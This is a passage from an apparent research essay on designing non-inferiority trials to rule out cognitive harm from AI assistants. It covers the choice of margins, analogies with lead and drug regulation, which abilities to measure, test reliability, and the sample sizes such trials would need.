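### Would anyone notice the loss?

One possible threshold is the smallest loss that a person would notice. For general ability, this standard is lenient. One person's IQ score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so someone who took the test twice would have to drop 8 to 11 points before a psychologist could be confident that the fall was real. People may not notice a loss in daily life either. The Turkish students who did worse in the exam after practising with a plain chatbot didn't believe they had learned less.

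An American court has considered this argument. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit on lead in the air, aiming to prevent an average loss of more than two IQ points among children living near sources of lead. Battery recyclers sued, arguing that nobody can detect a two-point loss in an individual. The judges upheld the limit and replied that this argument confused the risk to one person with the risk to a population, according to FindLaw's text of *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

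### What a small loss does to a population

About 2.3% of people score below 70 on an IQ test, which is 2 SD below the average of 100. If everyone lost 0.1 SD, or 1.5 points, anyone who used to score between 70 and 71.5 would fall below 70. A score of 70 would then be 1.9 SD below the new average, and 2.9% of people would score below it. The same shift would reduce the share of people with very high scores.

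| Loss for everyone | IQ points | Share below 70 | Share above 130 | Extra people below 70, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.75 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2,800 |
| 0.1 SD | 1.5 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 6,000 |
| 0.2 SD | 3 | 3.6% | 1.4% | 13,200 |
| 0.33 SD | 5 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 25,000 |

Weiss (2011), in *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*, calculated that an IQ loss of 0.2 SD among the 76 million children in the United States would put 990,000 more of them below 70. He was objecting to FDA reviewers who had described a 0.18 SD effect on children's behaviour in a trial of food colourings as of "rather low magnitude".

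The total harm depends on how many people a loss affects as well as on its size. Bellinger (2011), in *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals*, estimated that a brain tumour lowers a child's IQ by about 12 points, while lead lowers it by about a third of a point in each of the less exposed half of American children under six. But brain tumours are rare, so his figures add up to about 37,000 points lost to them in that age group, compared with 23 million lost to lead. An assistant with many millions of users could likewise do a lot of damage even if each user's loss were small.

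This arithmetic has weaknesses. The people who cross the line were mostly just above it, as *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* points out, and a fall from 71 to 69.5 doesn't transform anyone's life. Counting only these people also leaves out everyone else's losses. The calculation only makes sense for a broad and lasting loss of ability, so a loss of 0.1 SD on a fractions test can't be treated as a loss of 1.5 IQ points.

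It also assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If one user in ten loses a full SD and the others lose nothing, the average loss is still 0.1 SD, but the share below 70 rises to 3.6%, the same as if everyone had lost 0.2 SD. A margin for the average therefore doesn't protect a badly affected minority, which would need its own margin.

### Comparisons with school and ageing

Researchers can make a margin easier to judge by comparing it with something familiar, such as the effect of a year of education on IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated this effect in a meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, but it depends heavily on which year of education is measured. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, argue that the meta-analysis's figure for higher education is too high because the underlying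 studies did not fully allow for cleverer people staying in education longer. They reanalysed one British data set and got a third of the original figure.

| Change | IQ points | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.2 | 0.35 |
| An extra year of compulsory school | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| A year of higher education, original estimate | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| A year of higher education, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.03 |

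A loss of 0.1 SD is about as large as the gain a child makes in three months of the first year at school, or the gain a student makes in nearly four years of university. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer who wanted a wide margin would presumably use the first because it makes the loss seem smaller.

Ageing has the same problem. The EBBINGHAUS margin was close to six years of normal decline, which would make 0.1 SD about three years. But people don't decline steadily. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) used tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, 3.5 years apart, and found that literacy rose on average until age 46 and numeracy until 41. On that evidence, a year of ageing improves a 30-year-old's scores. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled three studies from China, the United States and the Czech Republic,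 found a small decline starting in the thirties, so the two papers disagree about younger adults. Ageing is a reasonable yardstick only for older users. Lost sleep is a poor comparison for a lasting loss because people recover from it.

Hanushek and colleagues also made a comparison closer to the effect an assistant might have. They asked workers which reading and mathematical activities they did at least once a month. The yearly change in literacy was 0.108 SD more favourable for people who did all of them than for people who did none, or 0.055 SD after adjustment for occupation, education and sex. Disuse may not have caused this difference, since people who are losing a skill may avoid using it. But if it did, even a worker who gave up all these activities might lose only 0.05 to 0.1 SD in a year. A one-year trial with a margin of 0.2 SD could then pass an assistant that caused the slow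 loss people fear.

### A fixed fraction of a standard deviation

Many researchers set the limit at 0.2 SD, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed as the conventional size of a "small" effect. This makes trials easy to compare, but a small effect can still matter. The EMA expects a negligible difference to be smaller than the smallest difference patients would care about. The school district in Patra and Jha's example was willing to pay for a gain of 0.2 SD, and the typical educational programme achieves only half that. If schools pay for gains this small, they have reason to worry about equal losses.

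The SD also depends on who takes the test. If scores have an SD of 10 marks in the general population but 6 at a selective university, a margin of 0.2 SD is 2 marks for the first group and 1.2 for the second. Researchers should say which population's SD they are using.

For a broad and lasting loss of reasoning or memory, a margin of about 0.1 SD seems defensible. This is slightly stricter than the EPA's two IQ points (0.13 SD). The University of Copenhagen's *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, used a loss of one IQ point (0.07 SD) as its benchmark for lead. Neither figure establishes the right margin for AI. In its 2008 rule in the Federal Register, the EPA acknowledged that public health experts had no commonly accepted criteria for how much IQ loss to prevent, and it warned against using its two-point figure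 in other contexts.

### Trading a loss for a benefit

An assistant that saves people a lot of time might be worth a larger cognitive loss. Willems and colleagues think it can be patronising to assume that patients would never accept a slightly higher risk of death in return for fewer side effects, since they make this kind of choice whenever they agree to a risky procedure.

IQ loss can be roughly converted into lost productivity. The Oxford Lead Symposium cites older American studies that link a loss of one point to 2% lower productivity in later life. At that rate, a loss of 1.5 points would lower a worker's productivity by 3%, equivalent to about 1.2 hours of a 40-hour week. An assistant that saved the worker three hours a week would seem to more than offset this, but a lasting loss would continue after the worker no longer had the assistant. The employer may also get most of the benefit.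 And when a doctor's skill declines, the harm falls on patients, who never agreed to that trade-off.

The EMA doesn't accept a drug's expected advantages as a reason to widen the margin. Companies have to demonstrate those advantages in the trial, and regulators then weigh them against the loss. AI developers could likewise keep the margin unchanged and measure time saved as a separate endpoint.

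### Margins too small to test

One objection to a strict margin is that nobody could meet it. Ruling out a loss of 0.01 SD takes about 100 times as many people as ruling out 0.1 SD. If every product fails for lack of participants, the test can't distinguish a careful tutor from a chatbot that hands out answers, and developers have no reason to run it. Willems and colleagues point out that in medicine an overly narrow margin also does harm, because patients stay on a burdensome treatment when a gentler one would have been good enough.

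This is a good argument against 0.01 SD, but it doesn't justify choosing whatever margin the budget allows. When no feasible trial could exclude a loss that matters, the EMA advises admitting that the claim can't be shown to the expected standard, rather than inventing an achievable margin. A developer that considers 0.1 SD important but can only afford to rule out 0.2 SD should report both facts. One possible compromise, based on the FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs, is a looser margin before release and a stricter one afterwards. Even a strict margin has to cover the combined loss from more than one release, because small losses could add up over successive versions.

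### Who sets the margin, and when

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show how much choosing the margin late can inflate the number of successes. They examined whether GPT-4 could predict the results of survey experiments, and counted a success when its prediction fell within the margin of the human result and a prediction of "no effect" did not. They calculated that over 156 comparisons, a useless predictor would have 1.58 successes by luck if the margin were fixed at 0.20 SD, and 48.9 if someone could pick a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions. A developer should therefore publish the margin and the reasons for it before recruiting anyone.

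A margin published early can still be a bad one, and a developer running its own trial benefits from a wide margin. Medicine has not solved this problem. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that 24 of 114 trials gave no justification for the margin, even though the documents that should have contained it were available. Willems and colleagues found that researchers mostly took their margins from earlier trials without further argument. Practice is improving, though. According to *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, the share of trials that drew on patients' values rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 20.7% in 2019.

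The lead limit is a better model because the companies that released the lead could object to the number but not choose it. The EPA set the limit after taking advice from an independent scientific committee and comments from the public, and a court then reviewed the decision. The committee considered a population loss of one or two IQ points "highly significant" and wanted 99.5% of people protected from it. The EPA adopted a less strict goal, which was to keep the average loss below two points among the most exposed children.

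An AI developer could pay for a panel to set the margin before the trial and publish its reasoning. Willems and colleagues mention methods the panel could use, including exercises in which patients say how much effectiveness they would give up for a particular benefit. The panel should include both users, who may be reluctant to lose a convenient tool, and people who depend on users' skills, such as patients.

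### Skills that people no longer need

If every weakened skill counted as degradation, almost any useful tool would fail the test, including the calculator. Hanushek and colleagues found that skills declined in later working life only among people who used them less than average, so we should expect some decline in any skill an assistant takes over.

But whether someone still needs a skill depends on the assistant staying available and being right. An accountant loses little by no longer adding up columns by hand, but one who can no longer tell that a total is implausible can't supervise the software. It therefore makes sense to exempt skills that users knowingly hand over, and to keep a strict margin for those they need to check the assistant's work or cope without it. The panel would have to list the exemptions before the trial, because otherwise a developer could look at the results and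 declare any skill with a large loss obsolete.

### Children

The case for a stricter margin is stronger for children, who are still acquiring the skills that later learning builds on and will live with a loss for longer. The education estimates support this, because a year of school adds far more to IQ at the start of schooling than at university. If mental work matters most at that age, replacing it probably does the most harm then. The studies that the Oxford Lead Symposium cites also link a loss of one IQ point to a 4.5% higher risk of not finishing high school.

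American air pollution limits already have to protect sensitive groups as well as the average healthy person, and the court that upheld the lead rule accepted children as such a group. The cognitive trials did the opposite, allowing a wider margin of loss for the infants in GAS than for the adults in EBBINGHAUS.

A margin of one IQ point for children would follow the European benchmark for lead. It would require a trial about 2.25 times as large as one with a margin of 1.5 points, and the additional participants would all be children. The larger trial is easiest to justify for assistants that schools require pupils to use, because those pupils can't choose to avoid the risk.

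## Which abilities should be measured?

A margin applies to only one score. The diabetes drug saxagliptin stayed within its margin on one outcome but did harm on another. An assistant could likewise pass on one ability while harming another, or pass because researchers measured the right ability badly. No single endpoint covers failure to learn, loss of a skill, loss of general capacities and loss of persistence, so researchers need several.

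### The skill people used the assistant for

Most trials so far ended by testing people unaided on the task they had practised. Any damage from an assistant should appear there first, because that is the work the assistant took over.

Scores achieved with the assistant can't substitute for scores achieved without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that among 97 people who had played with AI help in a game scored by counting discs, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this doesn't show that it made anyone worse. But a trial that recorded only assisted scores would have tended to rank weaker unaided players higher.

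Researchers also need a delayed test, to tell a temporary dip from a lasting loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI averaged 89% on a programming assessment and students without it 69%. On a recall test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had not closed. Two days is long enough for people to get over the annoyance of losing a tool, but the result is weak evidence about effects a year later. Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI fact-checking tools, suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, and longer for tools that people use repeatedly at work or school.

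Delayed tests that cover only facts can also mislead, because they overstate the loss of someone who forgets the details of a topic but can still reason about it. Researchers therefore test transfer, which means using a skill on problems people haven't seen before. Trattner sorts these problems by distance. For a fact-checker, a near problem is a new claim on the same subject that needs the same kind of evidence, an intermediate one is on the same subject but needs different evidence, and a far one is on a different subject but needs the same strategy.

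A loss of ability would matter more if it extended to problems less like the ones users did with the assistant, but a trial is also less likely to find such a loss. Ten minutes of copying fraction answers might make someone worse at fractions, but probably not at judging health claims. A developer who tested only far transfer would be looking where any loss is likely to be smallest, and one who tested only near transfer would learn little about cognition in general.

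### General abilities and the willingness to use them

Standard tests of memory and executive function let researchers compare an assistant's effects with those of other suspected harms, such as the anaesthetic in the GAS trial. Researchers can also give the tests to every user, whatever that person used the assistant for. But they only measure what people can do for a few minutes when a psychologist asks them to.

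People may keep a cognitive ability but stop using it. In the University of Tartu's *Digital media may reshape people's willingness to invest cognitive effort*, the neuroscientist Jaan Aru uses this idea to explain why laboratory studies find so little effect of smartphones and social media on attention and memory. He proposes that constant easy rewards lower the value people place on mental effort, which would show up in long, demanding activities but not in short tests. Aru and his colleagues call for experiments to test this hypothesis. If it also holds for AI assistants, users could do as well as non-users on an hour of memory tests but give up sooner on a long report.

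A trial could measure persistence by giving people a long task that they are free to abandon. Liu and colleagues instead counted skipped problems. Counting only skips in their second experiment would have shown no clear harm, although the AI group solved fewer problems. Time spent on a task is harder to interpret, because a slow person may be thinking hard or stuck. Trattner recommends reporting time alongside accuracy.

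Critical-thinking tests come closer to what people worry about, but they are hard to mark because markers reward only what the marking scheme mentions. In the Bocconi business-case experiment, some students had training in causal reasoning. According to OpenAI, they produced a wider range of ideas and explained more clearly when those ideas might fail, but their marks were no higher because the scheme covered only how well they met two marketing goals. Such a scheme could also miss a decline in reasoning.

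### Judging oneself and catching the assistant's errors

People who overrate their own ability have little reason to practise or to ask for help. To measure self-assessment in their fraction trial, Maier and colleagues compared people's predicted test scores with their actual scores and checked whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the disc game, after a round without AI, people who had used it earlier rated their success higher than the controls rated theirs, although they had not done reliably better.

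Trattner recommends asking people for the probability that each answer is correct and then calculating a Brier score, the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who gets seven out of ten questions right and says "90%" every time scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. If she had said "70%" every time, she would have scored 0.21. A slider from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't allow this calculation, because the middle of the slider doesn't correspond to a known probability.

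For many office workers, checking the assistant's output may be most of the job that remains, so the ability to catch its errors should be a separate endpoint. Researchers can measure this only with an assistant that makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solution to every problem, so participants had no errors to catch. Trattner advises planting errors in both easy and hard questions, and reporting separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. Someone who rejects everything the assistant says will catch every error, but will also reject all of its correct answers.

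### Grades, self-report and brain recordings

Schools already collect grades, and students care about them, but a homework mark measures the student and the assistant together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve, and their scores rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones. Supervised, closed-book exams are a far better measure. Comparing a student's coursework and exam marks doesn't work well, because the two also differ in format, timing and stakes.

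Self-reports are easy to collect, and they can reveal whether people feel less engaged with their work. They can't support a claim of safety, because people often fail to notice a loss, as happened with the Turkish students. They can't establish harm either, because, as Trattner points out, workers who say they put less effort into critical thinking are describing an experience, which doesn't show that they have lost a skill.

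Brain recordings can show that people are making less effort, but not that they have lost any ability. Nobody knows how large a fall in connectivity corresponds to a given loss of ability, so researchers couldn't set a sensible margin. Recordings may help explain a loss that another test found.

### What makes a test able to rule out harm

A noisy test makes any loss look smaller when researchers express it in SDs. How much smaller depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

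measured loss = true loss × √reliability

On a test with a reliability of 0.5, a true loss of 0.2 SD would appear as 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14 SD. The last column below gives the true loss that would appear as 0.1 SD.

| Reliability | How a true loss of 0.2 SD appears | True loss that appears as 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.19 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 0.7 | 0.17 SD | 0.12 SD |
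| 0.5 | 0.14 SD | 0.14 SD |
| 0.3 | 0.11 SD | 0.18 SD |

An unreliable test makes it easier for a harmful assistant to pass. Suppose a trial has 2,000 people in each group and a margin of 0.2 SD, and the assistant causes a true loss of exactly 0.2 SD. With a perfectly reliable test, the assistant would pass 2.5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.5, the measured loss would shrink to about 0.14 SD, and the assistant would pass about 46% of the time. Recruiting 4,000 people for each group would raise that to about 75%, because the larger trial would measure the shrunken loss more precisely. Researchers could correct for this by reducing the margin to 0.14 SD as well, but they would then need twice as many people.

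Some attention tests have low reliability because they score people on the difference between two reaction times. One such test compares how quickly people name the colour of a word's ink when the word matches the colour and when it doesn't. If each time has a reliability of 0.9 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5, because subtracting removes most of the stable differences between people but keeps the noise.

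Short tests are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues used three final problems. A standard formula, applied to the control group's average and SD in their second experiment, gives a reliability of about 0.64. At that reliability, the 0.20 SD loss they measured would correspond to a true loss of about 0.25 SD. The same formula gives about 0.76 for Maier and colleagues' six-question test. Both figures are rough because the formula treats all the questions as equally hard and ignores day-to-day changes in the people taking the test. Longer tests need not be expensive to mark. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites work in which AI-marked written answers reached conventional standards of reliability with as few as 14 questions.

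A test can give very consistent scores and still be useless for detecting harm. Psychologists estimate how able a patient with dementia used to be by asking them to read irregularly spelled words aloud, because this skill tends to survive while others decline. A trial that relied on such a test would make almost any assistant look harmless. A trial needs a test that is sensitive to change, and the best evidence of that is that something else, such as an assistant that gives answers, has already lowered people's scores on it.

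The questions also need to be moderately difficult, so that a loss of ability shows up in the scores. Suppose everyone loses 0.2 SD of ability. On a question that half of them could answer before, the share who get it right drops from 50% to 42%. On a question that 98% could answer, it drops only to 97%. The control group in the reading experiment by Liu and colleagues averaged 89% on three questions, which left little room to distinguish good readers from very good ones. A test that is too hard can also hide a decline, because people who are already guessing can't do any worse. Trying the questions on a small group first reveals both problems.

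Finally, people usually do better the second time they take a test, as both groups did in EBBINGHAUS. This can hide a decline when researchers compare people only with their own earlier scores. A control group solves that problem, and giving people the same sets of questions in different orders prevents an easy set from being mistaken for an improvement. But each test without the assistant is also practice without it, so users tested every month may keep a skill that ordinary users would lose. Trattner's protocol randomly excuses some participants from the earlier test so that researchers can see whether taking it changed the later result.

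### One endpoint or several

EBBINGHAUS set a margin for only one score. This keeps the verdict simple and the trial small, but a pass doesn't show whether abilities not measured by that score have declined.

Researchers could instead average several tests into a composite. Averaging reduces noise and makes sense for tests of the same ability, but across different abilities it can hide a loss. Suppose a trial has five tests, each of a different ability, and a margin of 0.1 SD, and the assistant lowers scores on one test by 0.3 SD and leaves the others unchanged. The average loss is 0.06 SD. Averages vary less between people than single tests do, so this is about 0.08 or 0.09 of the composite's SD if the tests have correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. The assistant would pass in a large enough trial, despite a loss three times the margin in one ability. If it also improved another ability by 0.3 SD,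 the composite would not change.

The strictest rule is that the assistant must pass on every endpoint. As in an equivalence trial, researchers don't need to make the individual tests stricter under this rule, but the study loses power. If a harmless assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent endpoints, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten endpoints it is 35%. Abilities overlap, so the actual chance for five would be somewhere between 59% and 90%. To get back to 90% with five independent endpoints, each would need a power of about 98%, which takes roughly 50% more people.

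This rule penalises a developer for measuring more abilities, which is a reason to let an independent panel choose the endpoints as well as the margin. For an assistant that people use at work, a reasonable set might be delayed performance on the main skill, transfer to new problems in the same field, persistence on a long task, catching errors, and one standard test of reasoning. The assistant would have to pass all five. The researchers would publish intervals for everything else they measured, but a good result there would not make up for failing one of the five.

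### Testing with or without the assistant

Some people think that testing users without their assistant is a mistake. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers hold that a reliable tool can become part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries, and they argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Taking it away before a test would then be like testing someone else with part of their brain switched off. By the same reasoning, the fair test of someone who always has an AI assistant is how well the two perform together.

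The argument depends on Otto always having the notebook at hand, consulting it easily, and trusting it automatically. AI assistants don't meet these conditions well. An independent analysis commissioned by AI Leap, Estonia's national programme for AI in schools, lists service failures and price rises as risks. Developers also replace the underlying model, sometimes with one that behaves differently. And people shouldn't trust an assistant automatically, because it makes mistakes, and spotting them takes the abilities at issue.

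Assisted scores can also hide a decline. If the model does most of the work, a strong user and a weak one may hand in equally good answers. Upgrading the model halfway through a trial could raise users' scores even as their unassisted abilities fell. Assisted performance is the right measure for a skill that users have knowingly handed over for good, such as long division, but it isn't evidence that their own abilities are intact.

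Performance with the tool and performance without it are both worth measuring, provided that researchers don't confuse them. Trattner gives an invented example in which people practise a task with an AI tool and later do it alone. They get 70% right, the same as people who practised without AI, while people who didn't practise at all get 60%. Having the tool available adds 20 percentage points to its users' accuracy. Those 20 points measure only how useful the tool is, since its users do as well alone as people who practised without it. Anyone who looked only at the drop when the tool is taken away might wrongly conclude that it had made people dependent and weakened their skills. Evidence of a loss has to come from comparing the tool's users with other people.

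A test taken "without the assistant" also has to exclude equivalent help. If people are allowed to search the web during the test, their search results may include AI-written summaries. OpenAI turned them off for the control group when it tested study mode.

### When the maker supplies the yardstick

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking how ChatGPT affects students over months. It developed the suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, an education research group. OpenAI justified the suite by rightly pointing out that short-term test scores can miss a trade-off, such as better recall but less persistence.

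The suite has five parts:

- instructions that change how the model teaches
- software that finds "learning moments" in students' conversations
- graders that score those moments, for example on whether the student achieved their aim
- graders that follow the same student's conversations over time, looking at things like engagement and persistence
- established tests from other organisations, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after a period of use, covering abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory

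Only the last of these could show what students can do by themselves. The first changes the assistant, and the other three measure how students behave while using it. A student who keeps working at a problem because the chatbot encourages her has not shown that she would do so alone. Even the established tests have a drawback, since a control group that normally goes without ChatGPT would have to open it to take them. The suite can also include exam results where schools supply them, and these would probably be more useful evidence.

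OpenAI said it would validate the suite before releasing it widely. The main validation study is the Estonian trial, whose findings were due later in 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. OpenAI didn't wait for them before using the suite. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the basis for introducing ChatGPT in the first group of countries in its education programme, which includes Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan. At the start of the new school year, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* described Tartu and Stanford as still "working with OpenAI to develop new tools for measuring learning outcomes", and called research findings on AI and learning "early and mixed".

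*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on Durham University's site about generative AI, questions the company's motives. It argues that having to invent a new measure to show that a product works invites doubts about the measure. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI published its mixed study mode results, works with outside academics, and has promised to publish the Estonian findings. But it still has a conflict of interest. OpenAI also says that it will use the suite to improve its models. Once a company has trained a model to do well with particular graders, high marks from those graders are weak evidence that students are learning.

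To validate the suite, researchers would need to show that its scores predict how well students later do alone on supervised tests that OpenAI neither wrote nor trained its models to satisfy. They could also give some students a chatbot that hands over answers. If those students' progress scores were as high as everyone else's, the suite could not detect the kind of harm that trials have already found.

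## How large and how long would the trial have to be?

Once a panel has chosen the margin and the tests, researchers can calculate how many people to recruit. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 SD at one point in time takes a few thousand people, which is ambitious but has precedents in medicine. A loss that builds up a little each year is much harder to rule out, and a short trial can miss some patterns of loss no matter how many people join it.

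### The basic formula

Suppose that each group has n people and that researchers express scores in SDs. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(2/n). As before, the assistant passes if the estimated loss lies more than 1.96 standard errors below the margin. If the assistant is harmless, the estimate will still vary by chance, but in 90% of trials it will show a loss of no more than 1.28 standard errors. A harmless assistant therefore has a 90% chance of passing if the margin is 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, standard errors wide. Setting 3.24 × √(2/n) equal to the margin and solving for n gives:

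n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / margin² ≈ 21 / margin²

A margin of 0.1 SD requires about 2,100 people in each group (21/0.1²). Julious's *Tutorial in Biostatistics* (2004) recommends remembering the figure 21 for quick calculations. It also points out that accepting 80% power instead of 90% reduces the sample by only a quarter but doubles the risk of failure, which here means failing to show that a harmless assistant is harmless.

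According to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a non-inferiority trial needs as many people as an ordinary trial designed to detect a difference the size of its margin. So safety trials have to be large because the losses that matter are small, not because the hypotheses are reversed. In 30 of the trials covered by *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the reviewers could express the margin in standard deviations (SDs). The median was 0.35 SD, which takes about 172 people in each group, and the smallest was 0.13 SD, which takes about 1,240. A margin of 0.1 SD would be stricter than any of these.

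The formula assumes that the assistant does no harm at all. If it does a little harm, researchers have to subtract the true loss from the margin before using the formula. A true loss of half the margin halves the result and so quadruples the number of people needed. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, calculate that with a margin of 0.1 SD, a true loss of a tenth of the margin raises the number in each group from 2,103 to 2,596, and a loss of a quarter of the margin raises it to 3,737. A gain of a quarter of the margin lowers it to 1,346.

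If a developer plans the trial assuming no loss and there is one, the assistant will probably fail. With 2,102 people in each group and a true loss of 0.05 SD, it would have only about a 37% chance of passing, even though the panel had judged a loss of that size acceptable.

### More realistic numbers

Researchers can cut the number of participants they need by testing everyone before the trial starts. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the last, the first test accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores, and the trial needs only 51% as many people. By a formula that Julious gives, three tests beforehand would reduce this to 39%, though further tests add little.

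The correlation is a guess until the trial is over, and it probably falls as the gap between the tests grows. If it turned out to be 0.5, the trial would need 75% of the original number of participants, about half as many again as planned. A small pilot study can give a misleading estimate. Knopov and Shvai found in simulations of machine-learning experiments that studies planned from a pilot's estimate of the variation tended to be too small, and that using the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval substantially reduced the problem.

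A trial in schools would need more participants. Researchers would usually randomise whole classes, since pupils in the same room would share the assistant. But classmates have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so 25 pupils in one class provide less information than 25 pupils chosen separately. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, times as many pupils as one that randomises pupils individually. Each class then provides about as much information as seven independent pupils, and even a very large class would provide no more than ten would. Recruiting more classes is therefore much better than recruiting larger ones.

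Researchers also have to allow for people who leave, usually by dividing the number they need by the fraction they expect to stay. In *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the plan for a trial of blood pressure drugs, the researchers needed 107 patients in each group and recruited 119 because they expected to lose 10%. The anaesthetic trial GAS lost about a quarter of its families, and allowing for that loss would mean recruiting about a third more. This method slightly overestimates the number needed if some people take tests before they leave. *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept* (Zhao and Edland, 2021) gives formulas that use these partial records. Recruiting extra people restores the trial's precision, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who leave are the ones the assistant harmed.

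The first two columns of numbers in the table use the basic formula. The last three assume the assistant is harmless, and each adds one of these adjustments to the column before it.

| Margin | Harmless assistant | True loss of half the margin | With a baseline test | And 25% dropout | And randomised by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 526 | 2,102 | 268 | 358 | 1,215 |
| 0.1 SD | 2,102 | 8,406 | 1,072 | 1,430 | 4,860 |
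| 0.05 SD | 8,406 | 33,600 | 4,290 | 5,720 | 19,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 52,500 | 210,000 | 26,800 | 35,700 | 121,000 |

*People needed in each group, with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power.*

With a margin of 0.1 SD, a trial that randomises individual office workers would need about 2,900 people in total. A school trial would need nearly 10,000 pupils in about 390 classes, compared with about 50 classes in the Turkish mathematics experiment. The school figure may be too high, because earlier test scores often explain differences between classes as well as between pupils. But Kupzyk, in a thesis on estimating power, found that dropout and unequal group sizes have a substantial effect, so researchers who ignore them will tend to overestimate their trial's power. Requiring the assistant to pass on five endpoints could add another 50% to the sample, and using an answer-giving assistant as a positive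 control would add a third group.

### Losses that build up

These numbers apply to a loss that is already present when people take the final test. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' scores by 0.02 SD a year. Nobody would notice this in the first year, but after ten years the loss would be 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points if it affected general ability. By the basic formula, a one-year trial would need about 52,500 people in each group to rule out a loss of 0.02 SD. To rule out a loss of 0.01 SD a year, which would reach 0.1 SD after ten years, it would need about 210,000 in each group.

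A margin that looks strict for a one-year trial can be very loose over a career. If an assistant passes a one-year trial with a margin of 0.1 SD, its users might still be losing almost 0.1 SD a year. At that rate, they would be nearly a full SD worse off after ten years.

Longer trials need fewer people, because a steady loss has more time to grow. Doubling the length doubles the total loss that researchers have to rule out, which cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. A ten-year trial would need about 526 people in each group to rule out a loss of 0.02 SD a year. But few people would agree to go without an assistant for that long, and the assistant would change in the meantime.

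This arithmetic also depends on the loss being steady, but at least two other patterns are plausible. The loss might level off, for example because people hand over a fixed set of tasks and quickly lose most of the related skill. Or it might start late. A trainee who relies on an assistant might keep up with colleagues for several years and fall behind only when the job begins to require judgement that the others built up by doing the routine work.

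Delayed effects on cognition are familiar in medicine. *Blood pressure targets for prevention of cognitive decline in patients with diabetes* describes a trial whose cognitive part is expected to run longer than its part on heart disease, because lower blood pressure takes longer to affect cognition. The researchers plan to follow 12,702 people until 1,374 have developed dementia or mild cognitive impairment. If 1.8% of participants developed either condition each year, five years of follow-up would produce only 785 cases and give the trial 62% power.

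The next table compares three hypothetical assistants that each lower their users' cognition by 0.2 SD over ten years. The first causes a steady loss. The second causes half of the remaining loss each year. The third causes no loss for three years and a steady loss after that. Each cell gives the loss by the end of a trial of the given length, followed by the number of people needed in each group to rule out a loss of that size.

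| Length of trial | Steady loss | Loss that levels off | Loss that starts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 SD: 52,500 | 0.10 SD: 2,102 | None: no number is enough |
| 2 years | 0.04 SD: 13,100 | 0.15 SD: 934 | None: no number is enough |
| 3 years | 0.06 SD: 5,840 | 0.18 SD: 687 | None: no number is enough |
| 5 years | 0.10 SD: 2,102 | 0.19 SD: 560 | 0.06 SD: 6,440 |
| 10 years | 0.20 SD: 526 | 0.20 SD: 527 | 0.20 SD: 526 |

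A one-year trial of ordinary size would probably detect the loss that levels off. It could detect the steady loss only if that loss were enormous, and it couldn't detect the delayed loss.

Nobody knows which pattern is most likely for AI assistants. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models how AI changes the way people's reasoning and accumulated knowledge support each other. Depending on the assumptions, either ability declines smoothly or the stable level at which it would have settled disappears. The second possibility is worrying because a small further increase in reliance could then have a large effect. But the researchers did not estimate the model from data on AI users, and they describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis. The model shows that a sudden loss is mathematically possible but gives no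 reason to think it is likely.

### What repeated tests can recover

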